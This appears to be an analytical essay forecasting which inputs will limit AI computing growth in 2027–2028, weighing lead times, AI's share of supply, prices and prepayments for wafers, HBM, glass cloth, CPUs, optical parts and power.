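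The investment gap was a better warning for memory. Tunguz reports that a glut after the pandemic cost memory makers more than $20 billion and led them to cut wafer production by up to 40%. These cuts were under way in 2023, just as AI companies began to buy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit in mid-2025, and ordinary DRAM ran short late that year. A forecaster who noticed the gap at the end of 2023 could therefore have given 18 months to two years' warning, which is almost enough time to build a plant. Forecasters at the time expected an ordinary recovery, not a shortage.

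### AI's share of an input

AI companies can get more of an input by outbidding its other users, until little is left to take. Suppose AI uses 11% of an input and total supply grows by 15% a year. If AI demand doubles every year, AI's share grows by 74% a year (2 ÷ 1.15 = 1.74).

| Years from now | Share if AI demand doubles every year | Share if AI demand grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
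| 1 | 19% | 14% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% |
| 3 | 58% | 24% |
| 4 | 101% | 32% |

If AI's demand doubles every year, it reaches almost 60% of the world's supply in three years. In the fourth year AI would need slightly more than the entire supply, so outbidding every other buyer would no longer be enough. Two years before that shortage, AI's share still looks harmless, but a factory started then would not be ready in time.

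Anyone could have made this calculation from TSMC's July 2023 call. AI processors made up 6% of TSMC's revenue, and processes of 7 nm and below made up 53% of its wafer revenue. If nearly all AI processors used those processes, AI's share of advanced wafers was about 11% (6 ÷ 53). The second column then gives 58% for mid-2026. SemiAnalysis later estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026.

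The close match is mostly luck, because AI's share of all leading-edge wafers was still only about a tenth in 2025. A better calculation would have covered only the 3 nm process. If every AI chip of 2025 had used that process, AI would have taken about 27% of its output. At the same growth rates, that share reaches 47% in 2026 and 82% in 2027, close to SemiAnalysis's estimates of just under 60% and 86%. But the 27% comes from data published in 2026. Forecasters using the public figures of 2024 and early 2025 counted far fewer AI wafers and saw no danger.

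The result also depends heavily on demand. TSMC expected AI revenue to grow by close to 50% a year, which gives only 24% after three years. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said that the "short-term frenzy" could not be extrapolated. Ignoring that rule would have produced a better forecast, though it was sensible for an industry with a history of slumps. TSMC also expected AI to rise from 6% of its revenue to a "low teens" percentage in five years, but its own figures implied about a fifth, since AI revenue would grow by 50% a year and total revenue by 15% to 20%.

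Outbidding other buyers can also add only a limited number of chips. According to Chiam and colleagues, phone makers were due to receive about 437,000 wafers made on the 3 nm process in 2026. They calculated that giving all of those wafers to Nvidia would have produced fewer than 3 million more Rubin chips.

### Do prices and prepayments come first?

Prices mostly confirm a shortage that buyers already know about, while prepayments can reveal one that they expect.

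| Sign | When it appeared | What it told a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rental above $9 an hour | 2023 | Confirmed the GPU shortage |
| Heavy losses at memory makers | 2023 | Suggested a lasting glut; a shortage followed within about two years |
| Rising DRAM contract prices | Late 2025 | Confirmed the DRAM shortage |
| Higher 3 nm wafer prices | Second half of 2026 | Confirmed the wafer shortage |
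| Nvidia's payments for substrates and optical engines | 2026 | Possible warning for 2027–2028 |

Memory prices were misleading in 2023 because low prices encourage suppliers to cut back. Very low prices can therefore be a sign of a coming shortage over a period as long as the lead time. The sign is reliable only if demand recovers, so it is more useful with a forecast of AI demand than alone.

Prepayments reflect expectations further into the future because they are for later delivery. In May 2026, Epoch AI described reported offers by customers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. The offers came after HBM was short, but they showed that customers expected the shortage to last longer than it takes to install a line. Long contracts are harder to interpret. A buyer who signs for three years probably fears a shortage, but the seller may fear a glut, because a seller who was certain that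 prices would keep rising would prefer short contracts.

### The bullwhip effect

Orders are a less reliable sign of final demand the further a supplier is from the final user. A small change in final demand causes larger and larger swings in orders up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. In the example below, each company keeps two months of stock and assumes that its latest orders will continue. Deliveries are immediate, and final demand rises once, by 10%.

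| Monthly orders | Before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final users' demand | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Cloud company's orders for chips | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Chip designer's orders for substrates | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Substrate maker's orders for glass cloth | 100 | 370 | 0 |

In the first month the cloud company orders 110 chips to replace those it used and 20 more to raise its stock. The chip designer assumes that orders of 130 will continue and raises its own stock by 60. The orders reaching the glass maker nearly quadruple, then stop for a month, although final demand hasn't fallen. Real companies forecast more carefully, but delivery times of months or years make the problem worse.

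Double ordering exaggerates demand further. Suppose buyers need 100 units, suppliers can make 80, and buyers place duplicate orders for 50 of those units with other suppliers. Orders total 150, so the shortage looks like 70 units instead of 20. When suppliers can make 100, buyers cancel the duplicates, and orders fall by a third even though no one is using less. Duplicate requests for grid connections distort electricity forecasts in the same way.

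A forecaster should trust the order books of glass or turbine makers less than those of chip designers, and look for evidence of actual use, as TSMC does when it checks on AI data centres.

Tunguz argues that relieving one bottleneck moves it to the next component after "a predictable delay". The dates he gives support this only weakly, because the gaps between shortages became shorter. GPUs ran short in early 2023, memory 18 months later, server processors in late 2025, and hard disks in 2026. His warning about overbuilding is more convincing, because new American capacity for electrical transformers and new turbine production lines will open in 2027 and 2028, and their owners will have to pay for them even if orders collapse.

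### The chance that everything suffices

A forecaster who checks inputs one at a time can easily become too optimistic. If four inputs each have an independent 80% chance of being sufficient for some target, the chance that all four suffice is only 41% (0.8⁴), so a shortage of at least one is more likely than not.

The chances are correlated, because unexpectedly strong demand strains every input and TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its wafers. A simple way to model this is to assume that the four inputs sometimes succeed or fail together and otherwise vary independently.

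| Correlation between any two inputs | Chance that all four suffice | Average number short, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 |

When shortages of different inputs are correlated, the chance of having any shortage is lower, but more inputs run short at once. Wafers, HBM and packaging were all short in 2026, which fits a fairly high correlation. In such a year, fixing one input brings little relief. Some inputs also compete with each other, as when a factory makes more HBM and therefore less ordinary DRAM. If shortages never overlapped, the chance that all four inputs suffice would fall to 20%.

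Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 gives a range for the largest training run that each constraint would allow. If these ranges describe bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP has about a 50% chance of having enough power, 80% for chips and 82% for data, and delays between chips are almost no obstacle. The chance that everything suffices is only about a third if the constraints are independent, and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch AI called such a run likely, which suggests a probability above 50%.

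It is too early to score this method's forecasts for 2030. Someone using it in 2023 would have correctly predicted that some input would run short in the next few years, but not which one.

### The substitution objection

Analysts who study bottlenecks often identify a real limit on an input but wrongly predict that progress will slow. They can see the obstacle in detail, but the ways around it may not exist yet. Growth that looks like one smooth curve may come from a series of technologies, each of which slows down as another takes over. In that case, extending the trend would give a better forecast than correctly explaining why the current technology must reach a limit.

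The AI record strongly supports this objection. Developers filtered web pages better when hand-picked text became scarce. xAI brought in gas turbines when it could not get grid power, and chip designers turned to Intel for packaging. Total AI computing capacity kept growing quickly through every shortage since 2023.

However, a substitute may not arrive in time. The largest training runs hardly grew between 2018 and 2021, even without a physical shortage. A substitute can also run short. Tunguz reports that cloud companies moved bulk data to hard disks when fast flash storage became too expensive. Western Digital and Seagate then sold out of data-centre disks for all of 2026.

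A forecast can allow for substitution by estimating the cost and delay a shortage would cause, instead of predicting that scaling will stop. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a shortage that cuts output by 20% puts the industry about three months behind, and one that halves output puts it nine months behind, if growth then returns to its old pace. If growth instead slowed to 1.8-fold a year for three years, the industry would end up 13 months behind, and would fall further behind until growth recovered.

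The cost of a bottleneck is what buyers pay for the next best option. In the earlier example, on-site power came to about 8% of the cost of an AI campus. The forecast "Slow grid connections will add 8% to costs at sites that cannot wait" is more useful and easier to prove wrong than "power will stop AI".

### Memory and wafers in 2027

For 2027, AI's share of each input is the clearest guide to which one will bind next. If AI takes 86% of 3 nm wafers that year, as SemiAnalysis expects, taking every remaining wafer would add only 16% to its supply. Nearly all further growth on that process would have to come from new capacity. 张 reports that TSMC plans to begin 3 nm production at a new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter, and two more in 2028, one of them in Japan. A new factory takes one to two years to ramp up after production starts, so most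 of the extra wafers will come in 2028 and 2029.

2 nm wafers should be easier to get than 3 nm wafers, at least at first. TSMC expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and phone makers are still important customers whom AI companies can outbid. Within two or three years, AI companies may run out of wafers to take from phone makers, as they did at 3 nm. Competition could become fierce sooner because phone makers are also moving to 2 nm to escape the 3 nm shortage.

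Almost all HBM already goes to AI, but memory makers can still convert lines that make ordinary DRAM. HBM used more than a fifth of all DRAM wafer capacity in 2026. If that demand doubles every year and total capacity grows by 15% a year, HBM will need about 60% of capacity by 2028. Memory makers would then have to divert a lot of capacity from phones, PCs and the servers that AI companies also need. HBM and 3 nm wafers are therefore the most likely limits in 2027, and both could easily bind at the same time.

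### Glass cloth, processors and optical parts

AI chips sit on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip package to the rest of the server. The best substrates contain T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated and so keeps large packages from warping. The Japanese company Nittobo makes most T-glass.

Prices strongly suggest that glass cloth will bind next. Its price rose more steeply than that of any other circuit-board material in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *市佔率超過9成 豐田織布機華麗轉身成AI擴產瓶頸？* (2026). The article also raises the possibility that looms could limit expansion, since Toyota has over 90% of the loom market. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, reported that the scarcest grades would remain in short supply through 2027. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass,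 and power* cites a forecast of a 10% to 20% gap in T-glass supply in 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the article is a digest drafted with AI help.

Nittobo plans to raise T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to DIGITIMES's *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (2026). That is about 38% a year, while the number of AI chips has grown by about 74% a year and their packages have become larger. Nittobo's latest extra investment is about $127 million, or 0.2% of TSMC's capex budget for 2026. AI companies could pay for that many times over, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The glass needs a special recipe and very thin weaving, and customers have to approve it. Taiwanese companies are preparing to compete with Nittobo, but DIGITIMES notes that their new capacity will add usable supply only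 after they reduce defects and pass customers' tests.

Glass cloth could therefore limit the supply of AI chips in 2027, although there is no sign yet of finished dies waiting for substrates. AI buyers can also take supply from makers of cheaper electronics. Making the substrate itself from glass is a longer-term alternative, and Yu (2026) reports in *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift* that it is getting closer to commercial use.

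Server processors (CPUs) ran short because AI agents use them to compile code and run tools. Tunguz reports that training clusters used one CPU for every eight GPUs, and that agents are pushing the ratio towards one to one. Intel's average server CPU price rose by 27% in a year, while the number of server CPUs it sold fell. But many of the newest CPUs use the same TSMC wafers as AI chips, and TSMC is working with customers to balance supply between the two. Part of the CPU shortage therefore comes from the wafer shortage, and a forecaster who treated them as separate shortages would count the same missing wafers twice.

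Nvidia has paid in advance for optical engines, and an analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call mentioned a tight supply of lasers for networking, according to 张. This evidence is reason to ask about lasers, but it isn't enough to predict that they will limit the industry.

### Turbines and local opposition

Lead times suggest that power is the most likely next bottleneck. The main turbine makers have sold out through 2029, and some have orders to 2031. Power suppliers also need to connect American data centres at nearly twice the 2025 rate. But some turbine orders may be duplicates or for projects that never get built, and AI companies have other sources of on-site power. Power is most likely to become the national limit in 2028 or 2029, when TSMC's new factories deliver more chips.

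Local opposition to data centres is much harder to forecast with these methods because it has no price to watch and no supplier who could invest more. Opponents can stop a project in one vote, while the developer may need years to prepare another site. A useful forecast would estimate how many gigawatts local authorities will refuse and how much of that capacity developers can build elsewhere. As long as other places welcome data centres, refusals are more likely to move and delay projects than to limit the national total. That would change if several large states adopted similar restrictions at the same time.

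### Where the methods disagree

| Candidate | Lead time | AI's share | Prices and prepayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Long | Nearly all | Long contracts into 2028 |
| 3 nm wafers | Long | 86% expected in 2027 | Modest price rises |
| 2 nm wafers | Long | Phones still important | Unclear |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo's expansion runs to fiscal 2029 | Unclear | Steep price rises |
| Optical parts | Unclear | Unclear | Nvidia has paid ahead |
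| Server CPUs | Long | Rising | Steep price rises |
| Gas turbines | Longest | Shared with other power users | Sold out through 2029 |

The two measures that differ most are lead times, which point to turbines as the next bottleneck, and AI's share of supply, which points to HBM and 3 nm wafers. AI's share is the better guide to when a shortage will start, because it measures how much spare supply is left, while lead times are the better guide to how long the shortage will last. Prices give a different ranking from both. The price of glass cloth rose steeply, although nobody has shown that glass cloth limited AI chip production. The price of 3 nm wafers rose by only about 15%, although a shortage of them probably did limit production.

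The evidence from investment is mixed. TSMC plans to spend about 50% more on capex in 2026 than in 2025, so it is no longer ignoring AI demand. But that spending will add little capacity before 2028, and analysts expect capex to grow by only about 20% in 2027.

The chances below are rough judgements based on this evidence, not the output of a formula.

| Expectation | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|
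| TSMC will still describe its leading-edge capacity as short | January 2028 earnings call | 80% |
| At least two of the three HBM makers will say that their 2028 output is sold out | End of 2027 | 70% |
| Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom will blame substrates or glass cloth for missing a sales forecast | End of 2027 | 20% |
| Nvidia or Broadcom will say that a shortage of lasers or other optical parts limited its sales | Mid-2028 | 35% |
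| Intel's average server CPU price will be lower than a year earlier | Last quarter of 2027 | 30% |
| At least two of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will name power or finished buildings, not chips, as their main limit | End of 2028 | 55% |
| One of those four will cut its capex forecast and blame local opposition | End of 2027 | 10% |

The forecast about power is the best test of whether lead times or AI's share better predicts the next bottleneck. If large numbers of chips are already waiting for power in 2027, the spare supply of electricity was smaller than it looked, and lead times deserved more weight. If TSMC is still rationing wafers at the end of 2028 and few chips are idle, buyers found more ways to get power without the grid than one would expect from the turbine makers' order books.
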